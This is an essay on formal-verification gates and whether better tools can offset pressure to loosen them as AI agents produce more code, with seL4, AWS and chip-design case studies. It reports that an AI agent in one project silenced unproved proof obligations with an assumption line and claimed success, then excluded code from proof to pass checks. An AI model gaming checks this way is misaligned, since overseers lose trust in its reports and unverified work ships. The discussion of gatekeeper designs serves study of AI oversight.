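# Strict verification gates and growing AI output: can usability gains outpace the pressure to loosen?

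## What a strict gate costs, and the two predictions about its future

A gate is a check that work must pass before people merge, publish, deploy or run it. A test suite is a gate if a failed test keeps new code out of the product. A colleague who has to approve a change is also a gate, and so is a journal's referee. Many gates are lenient and print a warning but let the work through. A strict gate blocks work unless it can establish that the work is acceptable.

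The strictest gates require mathematical proof. Formal verification means proving that a program or design meets a specification, a precise written statement of what it must do. A specification for a sorting routine might require that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the elements of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Verification software splits the claim that the program meets its specification into many small statements, called proof obligations, and the program counts as verified once each of them has a proof. These proofs can run to many thousands of lines, but nobody needs to read them because a proof checker, a small program that mechanically accepts or rejects finished proofs, checks every step. Finding a proof may take months of skilled work, but checking it takes only machine time, and the result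 is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

People still have to trust that the checker is sound, that the specification captures what they meant, and that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Engineers call all of this the trusted base.

A strict gate can pass bad work with a valid proof if the specification is wrong, and it can also reject acceptable work. Proof gates cannot avoid false rejections entirely, because no algorithm can settle every question about every program's behaviour (Henry Rice proved a general form of this in 1953), and a strict gate rejects whatever it cannot settle. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example. Philipp, who works at the German security firm secunet, had AI agents write cryptographic software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language built for proof. The code was correct, but the automatic solvers could not prove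 two true statements, one about byte positions in an encryption scheme and one about rearranging a block of bits. The agent had to finish both proofs in Isabelle, a different and more laborious proof system, before the code could pass.

Episodes like this make up a gate's friction, the human time and delay it adds to each change. The total load is friction multiplied by the number of changes. AI systems are increasing the number of changes very fast. Better tools reduce friction through quicker checks, clearer error messages, and repair loops, in which an AI agent reads the gate's error message, changes the work and resubmits it. The pressure to weaken the gate depends on how fast the number of changes rises compared with how fast friction falls.

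### Checking an AI's outputs instead of the AI

Besides catching ordinary bugs, proof gates matter to AI safety because nobody can prove much about how a large AI model, with its billions of numerical parameters, will behave. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose leaving the model opaque and putting a gate between it and the world. Their design has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the effects people will accept; and a verifier, which must produce a checkable certificate that an output meets the specification according to the world model. No output takes effect without the verifier's approval. People now call this arrangement a gatekeeper.

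One of the proposal's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA. An AI system submits a sequence, and the machine makes it only if the verifier can show that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The machine therefore refuses harmless sequences that nobody understands well enough, and these false rejections are acceptable under the proposal.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. Refusal can also be dangerous, because nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. The design therefore needs a simpler trusted backup that takes over when the gate closes.

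They also foresaw that a costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it, and that testing every new AI system from scratch is costly. They propose amortising the cost, since checking one more system should be cheap once good specifications and verification methods exist. Much of the later argument depends on whether this is true.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, criticized the design in an October 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argued that it moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, which for DNA would require biological knowledge nobody has. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea of having AI write verified software, but thought that restricting AI to such software would be uncompetitive, because explicit programs will not beat machine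 learning at what it does best.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put serious money into the proposal, building its Safeguarded AI programme around it with Dalrymple in charge. But according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models improved faster than the programme's plan had assumed, so paying a dedicated team to train AI for this workflow no longer looked worthwhile. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into open tools for verification. By May 2026 the new programme director, Ammann, was writing in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had "become less likely". The programme's first target is now verified software for cybersecurity. The gatekeeper has therefore lost ground as a policy for all powerful AI, but the same idea is much further along in code and mathematics, where the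 "world" is already a formal system.

### How a gate loosens while it stays on

Organisations usually loosen a strict gate rather than switch it off. Loosening here means any change that lets more unestablished work through, and it can happen in at least five ways.

- Someone grants an exception. In a proof, one line telling the prover to take a statement as given is enough. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations in its first attempt at an encryption scheme, it silenced them with exactly such a line and reported success. A person caught it.
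- The scope shrinks. Philipp then forbade that use of assumptions, and in later work the agent took whole stretches of code out of the proof with a different setting. Philipp could not ban the setting outright, because code that talks to the network does need it.
- The specification gets weaker. The gate still demands a complete proof, only of less. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". A program that always returns nothing satisfies it.
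- A limit goes up. Changes longer than 200 lines needed a second reader, say, and now only those longer than 1,000 do.
- A block becomes a warning, which people can read or not.

A gate can also become easier to pass without loosening, so a rising pass rate alone doesn't show whether it has loosened. When Philipp's agent moved to Isabelle, it got correct code through a gate that was just as strict, because the statements now had proofs. Giving a prover more time doesn't loosen the gate either, as long as the prover must still complete the proof.

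Bypass is different again: the gate keeps its rules and somebody gets work into use without passing it.

Software can catch some kinds of loosening. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes automatic checks on the proofs. One rejects any proof that contains an unproved assumption. Another plants bugs in the verified code and confirms that the proof then fails; if it still passes, the specification was too weak to rule out the bugs. A third requires an example that meets the specification's conditions, because a promise about an impossible situation is trivially true. These checks would catch the silenced obligations and probably the empty list, but not a manager's decision to verify fewer components.

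### The hopeful prediction

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that most software has no proofs because, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. The operating-system kernel seL4, a standard success story, needed about half a person-day of proof work for each line of code. Language models are now getting good at writing proofs, and Kleppmann expects the process to become fully automatic within a few years. If a model invents nonsense, it does no harm, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. Verification would then become affordable for far more software, just as the growing amount of AI-written code makes it more necessary. People could stop reading the code, much as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

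Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty then moves to writing the specification, which takes expertise and care. Writing a specification is still far quicker than writing the proof by hand, so Kleppmann counts this as progress. Kleppmann expects the last obstacle to be engineers' habits.

In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, made a related case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura argues that the slowness of writing code by hand was useful because it forced people to think about design, and that AI removes this slowness. De Moura would "replace human friction with mathematical friction" by letting AI work at full speed but requiring it to prove its work, while people focus on defining what correct means.

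Much of this depends on how the gate reports failure. Many automatic provers return only pass or fail, which gives an AI agent little to work with. A proof assistant such as Lean shows after each step what is still to be proved and which facts are available. De Moura also points out that proofs found by heuristic solvers often break when the solver is updated or when someone rewrites a specification in an equivalent form, so work that previously passed is falsely rejected. Lean's kernel, which is a few thousand lines long, checks every step, and independent versions in other languages serve as a cross-check.

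De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. A general-purpose AI model, with little human guidance, rewrote it in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and the AI then proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. The theorem covers inputs under a gigabyte, a limit the AI chose because it was enough to finish the proof. De Moura also suggests an easier way to specify what a program should do. A person writes a slow program that is obviously right, and the AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same output.

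The hopeful side's best figures on time and money come from Philipp's project, a collection of verified security software with 49,280 proof obligations, all proved. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and 150 euros in AI model fees. For one of them, a post-quantum scheme called FrodoKEM, Philipp estimates that a junior SPARK developer needed six weeks, while supervising the agent took six hours. After allowing for review and set-up, Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, but calls this single comparison illustrative only. The proofs also establish less than their number suggests, because for all the post-quantum schemes and network protocols they show only that the program will not crash or read memory it should not. They do show that the code computes the right thing for the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange primitive.

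Hickey reports an experiment on five Rust components in which an agent cost more in every case when it had to specify and verify its own code. The largest premium was just under three times the ordinary cost, and the three smallest were below 1.4 times. Premiums of that size are easy to justify where bugs are expensive. But verification still costs more, so de Moura's claim that verified software will become as easy to generate as unverified software remains a forecast.

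### The opposing prediction

Even when proofs are inexpensive, people still have to do some of the work, and that work grows with the volume of AI output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on this observation. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

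Limited evidence from software teams is consistent with this. An engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing a piece of AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the output, so the backlog moves to the checking stage.

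Both are about people reading code, which Kleppmann wants to eliminate. A harder test is to assume the automation that optimists expect and see how much human work remains. A hypothetical company with a proof gate handles 1,000 changes a week. The gate wrongly rejects 5% of them, and each false rejection takes someone two hours to handle. Every change also needs six minutes of specification review. AI agents then quadruple the volume, and a repair loop clears 90% of the false rejections without human help.

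| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| False rejections | 50 | 200 |
| False rejections left for people | 50 | 20 |
| Hours spent on those | 100 | 40 |
| Hours of specification review | 100 | 400 |
| Total load (hours) | 200 | 440 |
| Friction per change (hours) | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The gate is now much more pleasant to use, but it takes more than twice as many hours to run. The weekly load is $L = N\,[\,p(1-r)h + s\,]$, where N is the number of changes, p the share wrongly rejected, r the share of those repaired automatically, h the hours needed to handle each remaining one, and s the review time per change. Better repair reduces only the first term, so even if r reached 100%, the company would still spend 400 hours a week reviewing specifications. To get back to 200 hours with its current repair loop, it would need to cut review from six minutes per change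 to 2.4.

The two bottom rows of the table matter to different people. An engineer deciding whether to bypass the gate considers only one of the 4,000 changes, and compares the trouble of passing with the trouble of not passing. That decision depends on friction per change, and more precisely on friction in the bad cases, since someone who has just lost two hours to a false rejection is more tempted to bypass the gate than someone who spent six minutes on a review. False rejections used to affect 50 people a week and now affect 20.

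The organisation has to staff the gate for all the changes together. At 40 hours a week per person, this used to take five full-time staff and now takes eleven. Management can hire more people, slow the agents down, or change the rules. If it changes the rules, the obvious place to save time is specification review, which now makes up 91% of the load and which no checker can do. Better usability can therefore reduce bypassing while also strengthening the case for loosening the gate.

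A check of fixed length takes up a larger share of the cycle as writing gets faster. If a person takes eight hours to write a change, a 60-minute check accounts for 11% of the total time. If an agent writes the change in ten minutes, the same check accounts for 86%, and it would have to finish in 75 seconds to return to 11%. Repairs add to the delay, because each resubmission may require another run, and a full run of Philipp's proofs takes hours. An agent can start something else while it waits, which helps when the tasks are independent but does little when the next step builds on the last. OpenAI has described waiting as expensive when discussing its own agent-written code.

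### When it pays to go round the gate

Whether someone bypasses a gate depends on more than impatience. Let c be the cost of passing it, q the chance of being caught after skipping it, P the penalty, H the expected harm that skipping does to everyone, and b the share of that harm that falls on the person who skips. Bypassing pays when

$$c > qP + bH.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that passing takes two hours, the chance of being caught skipping is one in ten, and the penalty is equivalent to ten hours of trouble. The expected harm is 20 hours of other people's time, of which the person who skips bears 2%. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 hours, which is less than the two hours needed to pass, so skipping benefits that person even though the expected harm is ten times the time saved. Skipping would no longer benefit them if a repair loop cut the time needed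 to pass to one hour, or if they bore half the harm.

Kleppmann notes that the last of these conditions rarely holds in software, where users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs. Catalini and colleagues see this as the central market failure. A firm that deploys unchecked AI work keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else, so skipping the check becomes "privately rational". Competition strengthens this incentive by raising c. If a rival skips the gate and ships first, the cost of passing includes the customers lost in the meantime, and better error messages won't reduce that loss.

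De Moura replies that c can be negative. In aerospace, cars and medical devices, certification already takes years, and a machine-checked proof could replace much of the testing. A firm with proofs would then reach the market sooner than one without. This seems right where a regulator or a demanding customer already insists on evidence and would accept a proof, but most software has no such customer.

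An AI agent is an unusual case under this formula because it has no salary or reputation to lose, so P may not deter it. Philipp concludes that an agent will weaken the question when that is the easier way to pass a check, and that reliability depends on checks it cannot fake. For agents, reliability therefore depends almost entirely on making q close to one and having detection automatically trigger a block.

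### Who checks the specification

All of this leaves the six minutes of specification review, and the sceptics' best material concerns those minutes.

Galois, a consultancy that has sold formal methods for years, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that no coherent specification can be written outside a few areas. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, the famous successes of verification, have clean mathematical descriptions, but a web browser does not. Galois spent several years on a formal description of the PDF format, and the result matched neither existing PDF readers nor anyone's settled view of what readers ought to do. Every reader silently fixes malformed files in its own way, so for most files in a large collection, nobody can say whether they are valid. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel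 quickly and then get stuck.

Even a simple request can be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4 because the 2 had a duplicate and should go entirely. A machine can prove a program correct against either reading, but only the user knows which is right. The same problem arose in Philipp's project, where an agent implementing SSH, the standard protocol for secure remote login, swapped two fields in the formula that derives the encryption keys. Every proof obligation passed because none specified the order of the fields, but the first encrypted message sent to a standard SSH program failed.

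When beginners use AI to write the specifications too, the results can include properties that cannot fail. Hillel Wayne, who teaches the specification language TLA+, reported finding such properties in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, his March 2026 response to Kleppmann and de Moura. One project defined an import as allowed if the data was signed or the policy permitted unsigned data, then verified that signed data could be imported, which the definition already guaranteed. Experts got better results, but Wayne thought this was little comfort if the aim was to spare people from becoming experts. He added that the whole article might be out of date by June. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, is sympathetic to Kleppmann but also worries that reading an AI-written specification is useless to anyone who doesn't know enough to find the holes in it. Catalini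 and colleagues add that using AI to check AI can produce false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. That objection applies to an AI that reviews a specification it drafted, but not to a proof checker.

Tools can help with some of these problems. Lahiri describes automatic tests that measure whether a specification rejects wrong outputs; one of them found the flaw in the "common elements" example that expert reviewers had missed. Lahiri also reports on TiCoder, which shows the user a few concrete cases where candidate programs disagree and asks which result is right. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. These were small benchmark problems, but users only have to answer yes or no about an example, which most people can do without knowing any logic.

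Hickey goes furthest, arguing that verification slows engineers down overall if they must read both the specification and the code. Hickey therefore proposes that they read only the parts of the specification that other components rely on. Automatic proof checks run before anyone starts reading. Hickey estimates that this approach would save more than 90% of review time, but no one has yet measured the saving.

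This proposal does point to the assumption that separates the two predictions, which is how often a change alters a specification. The invented company reviewed a specification for every change. Suppose instead that only a fraction f of changes alter a specification, and the rest are new code proved against an old one. The load at 4,000 changes is then 40 + 400f hours. It stays below the original 200 hours as long as fewer than 40% of changes alter a specification, and falls to 80 if one in ten does. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for this amortisation, in which one specification review serves many changes. It would let volume grow a long way before anyone had a reason to loosen the gate.

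The size of f depends on the kind of work. Galois lists stability while the system changes as one mark of a good specification. A compression library's specification is stable in this way, since every faster version must still return the original data. For a consumer product whose requirements change every week, the specification keeps changing too, and f may be close to one.

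## seL4 and Amazon Web Services: formal proof before AI agents

The small community behind the seL4 kernel and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), both ran proof gates on working software for years before AI agents could write proofs. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers moved everything they could, including file systems, networking and device drivers, out into ordinary programs. About 10,000 lines of code remain in the kernel.

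In July 2009 the developers finished proving, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Later proofs covered the compiled machine code and established security properties, for example that one program cannot read another's data without permission.

### What the first proof cost

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, report that the initial effort took about 20 person-years over four years and produced 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, counts 11 person-years, excluding the frameworks that other projects could reuse, and reports 8,500 lines of verified C code. Together, the two line counts give about 24 lines of proof per line of code.

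Klein and colleagues estimated that this cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering for embedded systems, but less than traditional high-assurance certification. It would therefore save money only for customers who would otherwise have paid for certification. Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, thinks that only a highly reusable component can justify the effort.

seL4's users fit that account. It has run on an optionally piloted Boeing helicopter, in national security systems and, since 2024, in NIO electric cars. In the helicopter programme, a team of professional attackers started with full control of a Linux virtual machine on board but could not affect the rest of the system. The same team had broken into the baseline versions of the programme's vehicles.

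### Effort grows faster than the specification

Klein and colleagues also used seL4's records to study what makes a proof take more work. The length of each kernel function's specification closely tracked the length of its C code (a correlation of 0.92), while the COSMIC function point, a standard industry measure of functionality, predicted code size poorly (0.19). Person-weeks rose in proportion to lines of proof, but lines of proof rose with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of distinct definitions it relies on.

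Together, these results suggest that effort is roughly $E = aS^2$, where S is the size of the specification and a is a constant that differs between projects. Doubling the specification would then quadruple the effort, and making it 10% larger would add 21%. If AI reduced the effort per line of proof to a tenth, the same total effort would cover a specification only about 3.2 times as large, because the square root of ten is about 3.2.

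The evidence for quadratic growth is weaker than Heiser suggests when he states it as fact. The researchers measured individual lemmas, not whole specifications, and studied only the initial writing of proofs, not their maintenance. A wider study of an archive of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit in about 50 of some 200 entries, although software verification was well represented among those 50.

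If the relationship holds, verifying several small components takes less work than verifying one large one. Splitting a specification of size n into k equal modules would reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)², or n²/k, so four modules would need a quarter of the work. Heiser calls this highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original. He also says that seL4's functions depend on each other too much to be separated. The programs that run on top of the kernel are easier to split. Most components in one of Heiser's example systems have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify components of that kind.

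### What later changes cost

The proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines by 2017 and to well over a million by 2026, while the kernel grew far less. The extra proofs cover new security properties, features and processors, and someone has to maintain them all. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification, says in its *seL4 verification roadmap* that any change to the kernel's code means updating the proofs for every verified configuration.

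For years even trivial changes needed an expert. The proofs depended on details such as the memory addresses of a particular board's devices, so moving the kernel to a new board meant editing proofs. When Proofcraft started on this problem, the kernel ran on 29 platforms and the proofs held for five. Its engineers then rewrote the proofs to treat many of those details as parameters. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Klein reports that the verified share of Arm platforms rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and that one new port needed no proof work at all. The rewrite achieved the amortisation that Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for, and it extended the gate to more platforms without weakening the gate's requirements.

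Extending the proofs to a new processor architecture takes much more work. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft finished the proof of correctness in 2024, the proof that programs cannot alter data without permission in 2025, and the proof that they cannot read it without permission in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). The last proof needed new techniques because some data stays in the processor's registers when the kernel switches from one program to another.

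A guarantee can also lapse while the code stays the same. seL4 once had a proven upper limit on the kernel's response time, calculated from instruction timings that Arm published. *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, from Trustworthy Systems, explains that Arm stopped publishing these timings for later processors, so the analysis could not cover those processors. The group, which created seL4, has had to rebuild the analysis for the open RISC-V architecture.

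### A feature that arrived years before its proof

The hardest test of the gate was a feature that users wanted before anyone could prove it correct. Mixed-criticality support (MCS) lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely. Heiser's example is a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds each time. If the loop has top priority, it can hold the processor long enough for the system to lose network packets. With MCS, a network driver can interrupt the loop, but only for a capped share of the time, such as 2 microseconds in every 10, so the loop can still meet its deadline.

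MCS changed much of the kernel. It began as an experimental branch and became a build option in version 11.0.0, in late 2019. An old copy of the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Project Roadmap* lists its proof as "deferred to Q4'20". Below his *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser told readers that work was continuing without full funding. A donation from the company XCalibyte later paid for a framework covering the kernel's roughly 500 C functions, but in *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* the Foundation was still asking for money to finish the proof. In March 2026 its *Development Roadmap* gave the third quarter of 2027 as the completion date. Proofcraft announced the proof of functional correctness for RISC-V on 29 June 2026, a year ahead of that date. The proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress.

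So a major feature was available for more than six years without a proof. Whether this counts as loosening depends on what the gate was meant to protect. The Foundation allows a feature into the main version of the kernel only if it has a proof or leaves the verified configurations unaffected. MCS entered under the second condition. Nobody weakened the specification, and no configuration lost its proof.

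The project also told users what was unverified. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* page lists what the proofs cover and named MCS as unfinished. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned users that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel. Releasing MCS with this disclosure seems better than the likely alternatives of holding it back for six years or calling it verified based on a less complete specification.

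But labels showing which configurations are verified protect only people who act on them. The Microkit, the project's own kit for building embedded systems, runs on the MCS kernel, so developers who took the recommended route were using an unverified configuration until the proof was completed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) reports a crash in a configuration that had no proof but was "generally assumed to be working". Another crash, on Intel-type processors with virtualisation switched on, remained possible from version 4.0.0 to version 13.0.0.

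According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Defects have turned up in unverified configurations and in every kind of code that the proofs assume is correct, such as the code that starts the machine. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since the unverified parts include some of the most complicated, such as support for several processor cores, but the same community wrote both. The MCS proof adds to the evidence, because some of the faults fixed in *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) came to light while Proofcraft was working on that proof. A later release fixed more problems, several of which Anthropic had reported. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, all the problems fixed in that release were outside the scope of the proofs.

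The separate configuration also made upkeep harder, because Proofcraft's engineers could not easily apply improvements in the main proofs to the MCS branch without doing the work twice. The plan is to make MCS the default once it has all the existing proofs, including the security proofs. That would end the duplication.

### Amazon's proofs on every code change

seL4's developers could let a proof lag for years behind a feature. AWS engineers change their code every day, on schedules that no proof team controls, and a proof of last month's version is of little use to them.

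An early use of formal proof at Amazon was on s2n, the company's implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) describes proofs about three parts of the code: message authentication, the random-number generator, and the sequence of steps that opens a connection. A tool turns the C code into a logical formula, and an automatic solver checks whether the formula agrees with the specification. The build server repeats the check whenever someone submits a change, so a broken proof shows up like any other failed test.

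Because the solver searches for a new proof each time, a developer can usually rewrite the inside of a function without touching the proof script. Changing the function's interface or the layout of its data can break the script. On s2n, repairing it required specialists, including staff from Galois, the consultancy that doubts whether most software can have a specification.

Amazon then tried to hand more of the upkeep to ordinary developers. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong et al., 2020) describes four years of work with a bounded model checker, a tool that examines every possible run of a function up to a set input size and number of loop repetitions. The proof looks like a unit test, a short C program that calls the function, but it allows any input that meets certain conditions instead of one chosen example. The conditions are also written in C,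 so a C programmer can read them without learning logic. For example, a buffer counts as valid if its length does not exceed its capacity and the program may write to its memory.

The team applied the method to 171 functions in nine modules of AWS C Common, a library that other Amazon software builds on. Chong and colleagues also found that AWS developers were increasingly writing their own specifications. The method is convenient, but its guarantee is narrow. The checks mainly show that a function will not misuse memory within the chosen bounds, whereas seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what it should for every input. If proof effort grows with the square of the statement's size, keeping each statement small was also the most effective way to save money.

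Checks of this kind can finish within a working day. Amazon's Lambda service uses a program called Firecracker to run virtual machines, and 27 such checks run on each change to Firecracker's code. Kani's developers, who build Amazon's model checker for Rust, reported in 2023 that these checks take about 15 minutes. If an agent wrote a change in ten minutes, the checks would take up 60% of the 25-minute cycle.

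Amazon's developers wrote a compact model of Cedar, the company's language for access rules, first in the verification language Dafny and later in Lean. They proved properties of the model, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule allowing it. The product itself is separate, faster code in Rust. Nobody proved that the Rust code matches the model. Instead, a test program feeds millions of random inputs to both and compares the answers. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the proofs exposed four bugs and the random testing another 21. The team does not release a new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date, so the people who change the language are responsible for updating its proofs.

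*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2024) describes how AWS spent four years building a formally verified replacement for the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its services, about a billion times a second. The old engine had no specification, so the team wrote one and compared the new engine's decisions with 10¹⁵ real ones before switching over. The new engine ran three times as fast, and engineers can now optimise code they were once afraid to touch. This supports de Moura's argument that passing a proof gate can save more work than it takes.

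More recently, Amazon has taken on a proof much like seL4's in the same proof assistant. *Isabelle/HOL* describes the verification of the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. The proof relies on formal descriptions of Amazon's Graviton5 processor and the component's Rust code.

These cases are a small part of AWS's work on correctness. Brooker and Desai devote much of *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) to methods that take less effort than full proof, including checking a design before anyone writes the code, random testing, simulation and deliberately causing faults. Full proof appears mainly at security boundaries, where one error could expose many customers. All of these accounts come from people who built or used the tools, so they are better evidence of what ran than of how much other engineers minded using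 them.

### What held proof back

seL4 and AWS are exceptions, and surveys give some idea of why so few others followed. Woodcock and colleagues (2009), in *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience*, collected reports on 62 industrial projects. Costs fell in 37% of them and rose in 7%, with no effect or no data in the rest, and 92% reported better quality. This looks like evidence against cost as the obstacle, but the sample contains only projects that chose formal methods, and many of them used something much lighter than full proof. It says nothing about the firms that looked at a bill like seL4's and declined.

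In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel and colleagues asked 130 specialists what limits adoption. The most common answer, from about 72%, was that engineers lack training. Majorities also blamed academic tools that nobody maintains professionally and a poor fit with how industry develops software. Many of these specialists teach the subject, which may incline them to see a shortage of teaching. Still, Gleirscher and Marmsoler got a similar result when they surveyed 216 professionals at about the same time. Their respondents expected formal methods to be useful but hard to use, and named scalability, skills and education as the main problems.

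If cost was the real obstacle to formal proof, cheap proof should spread first where users and specifications already exist. The sudden jump in the number of verified Arm platforms is a good precedent. The multi-core version of seL4 will be another test, as its proof is scheduled for the third quarter of 2028. AI agents can now write kernel proofs, and if they can do so as cheaply as the optimists expect, the multi-core proof should be finished much earlier.

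The training explanation predicts less, because somebody must still write and understand the specification. But that skill may be easier to learn than the surveys suggest. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reported that engineers learned the specification language TLA+ well enough to get useful results in two to three weeks. Learning to specify a design is much easier than learning to prove a kernel correct, and agents could take over the proof.

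If the tools held proof back, it should spread wherever it runs inside the normal build and reports failures in terms that programmers understand. Lower cost alone will do little. Amazon's experience fits this well, as does the view of Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, which sells an operating system built on seL4. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Dehnel-Wild calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted" and lists painful tools that barely work together and a history of promising too much.

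Cheaper proof would help least if the obstacle is lack of demand. A panel at the same summit described a deadlock in which nobody invests in the technology without a market, no market appears without a legal requirement, and no authority will require a technology that is still immature. The history of MCS suggests that cost and demand are hard to separate. The expertise and the users existed, but for years nobody wanted the proof enough to pay the full price. A lower price would have solved that problem even if demand had stayed the same, but it would do less for software whose buyers never ask for evidence.

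Regulation could create that demand, or accidentally suppress it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and early drafts of its standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. Andronick pointed out that the maker of a verified kernel would have got no credit for the proof and would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as the results of scanning source code for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted three additions from Andronick that recognise proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The standard is not yet final, and the Act applies in full from December 2027.

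## Chip design: better verification tools against more complex chips

Chipmakers had reason to verify their designs without a regulator, because they pay for many of their own mistakes. A software company can correct a fault with an update, but fixing a fault in a chip's circuits often requires a respin, which means changing the design, producing new masks (the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon) and manufacturing the chip again. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, writes in *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that a set of masks for a 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars and that a single respin can wipe out a product cycle.

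A chip passes through two gates. The first is tape-out, when the company sends the design to the factory. The second comes months later, when engineers have tested the first finished chips and the company decides whether to start production. Faults are much cheaper to fix before tape-out but harder to find, because engineers have to simulate the chip. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, reports that a full simulation of that processor ran at two or three clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real chip. All the simulation that a large server farm ran before tape-out covered no more than a few minutes of one finished chip's running time, so a rare fault could easily escape.

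### The Pentium division bug

The most famous bug to escape verification was in the Pentium, which Intel released in 1993. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a table that the chip used for division. The Pentium calculated a quotient one digit at a time in base four, looking up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries. Each digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. A digit could be slightly too large, because a negative digit at the next step would correct it. But the ratio of the remainder to the divisor had to stay between −8/3 and 8/3.

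Five entries held 0 when they should have held 2. Suppose the ratio is 2.6. Subtracting the correct value, 2, leaves 0.6, and multiplying by four for the next step gives 2.4, which is within the limits. Subtracting 0 instead leaves 2.6, which becomes 10.4 and is too large for later steps to correct.

Intel said that a faulty script had left out the five entries. The article concludes, from an examination of the transistors under a microscope, that 16 entries were missing because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, and that 11 of the omissions were harmless. If that is right, a proof that the circuit matched its intended table would have succeeded, and only an attempt to prove that the circuit divided correctly would have exposed the fault.

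Intel's testers noticed the errors in May 1994. The errors affected about one in 9 billion values, so Intel considered them trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October Nicely, a professor of number theory, found that three different Pentiums gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince an engineer that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. Intel reported a cost of $475 million before tax in its 1994 annual report.

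### Proof in ordinary chip projects

Formal tools reached the wider industry at about the same time. According to Siemens' *Part 11*, a post about the 2012 survey, the first products sold as formal verification were the equivalence checkers of the mid-1990s. These prove that two descriptions of a circuit, such as an engineer's original and a tool's optimised version, behave identically. Property checkers, which prove that a design obeys a stated rule, required more skill and spread more slowly.

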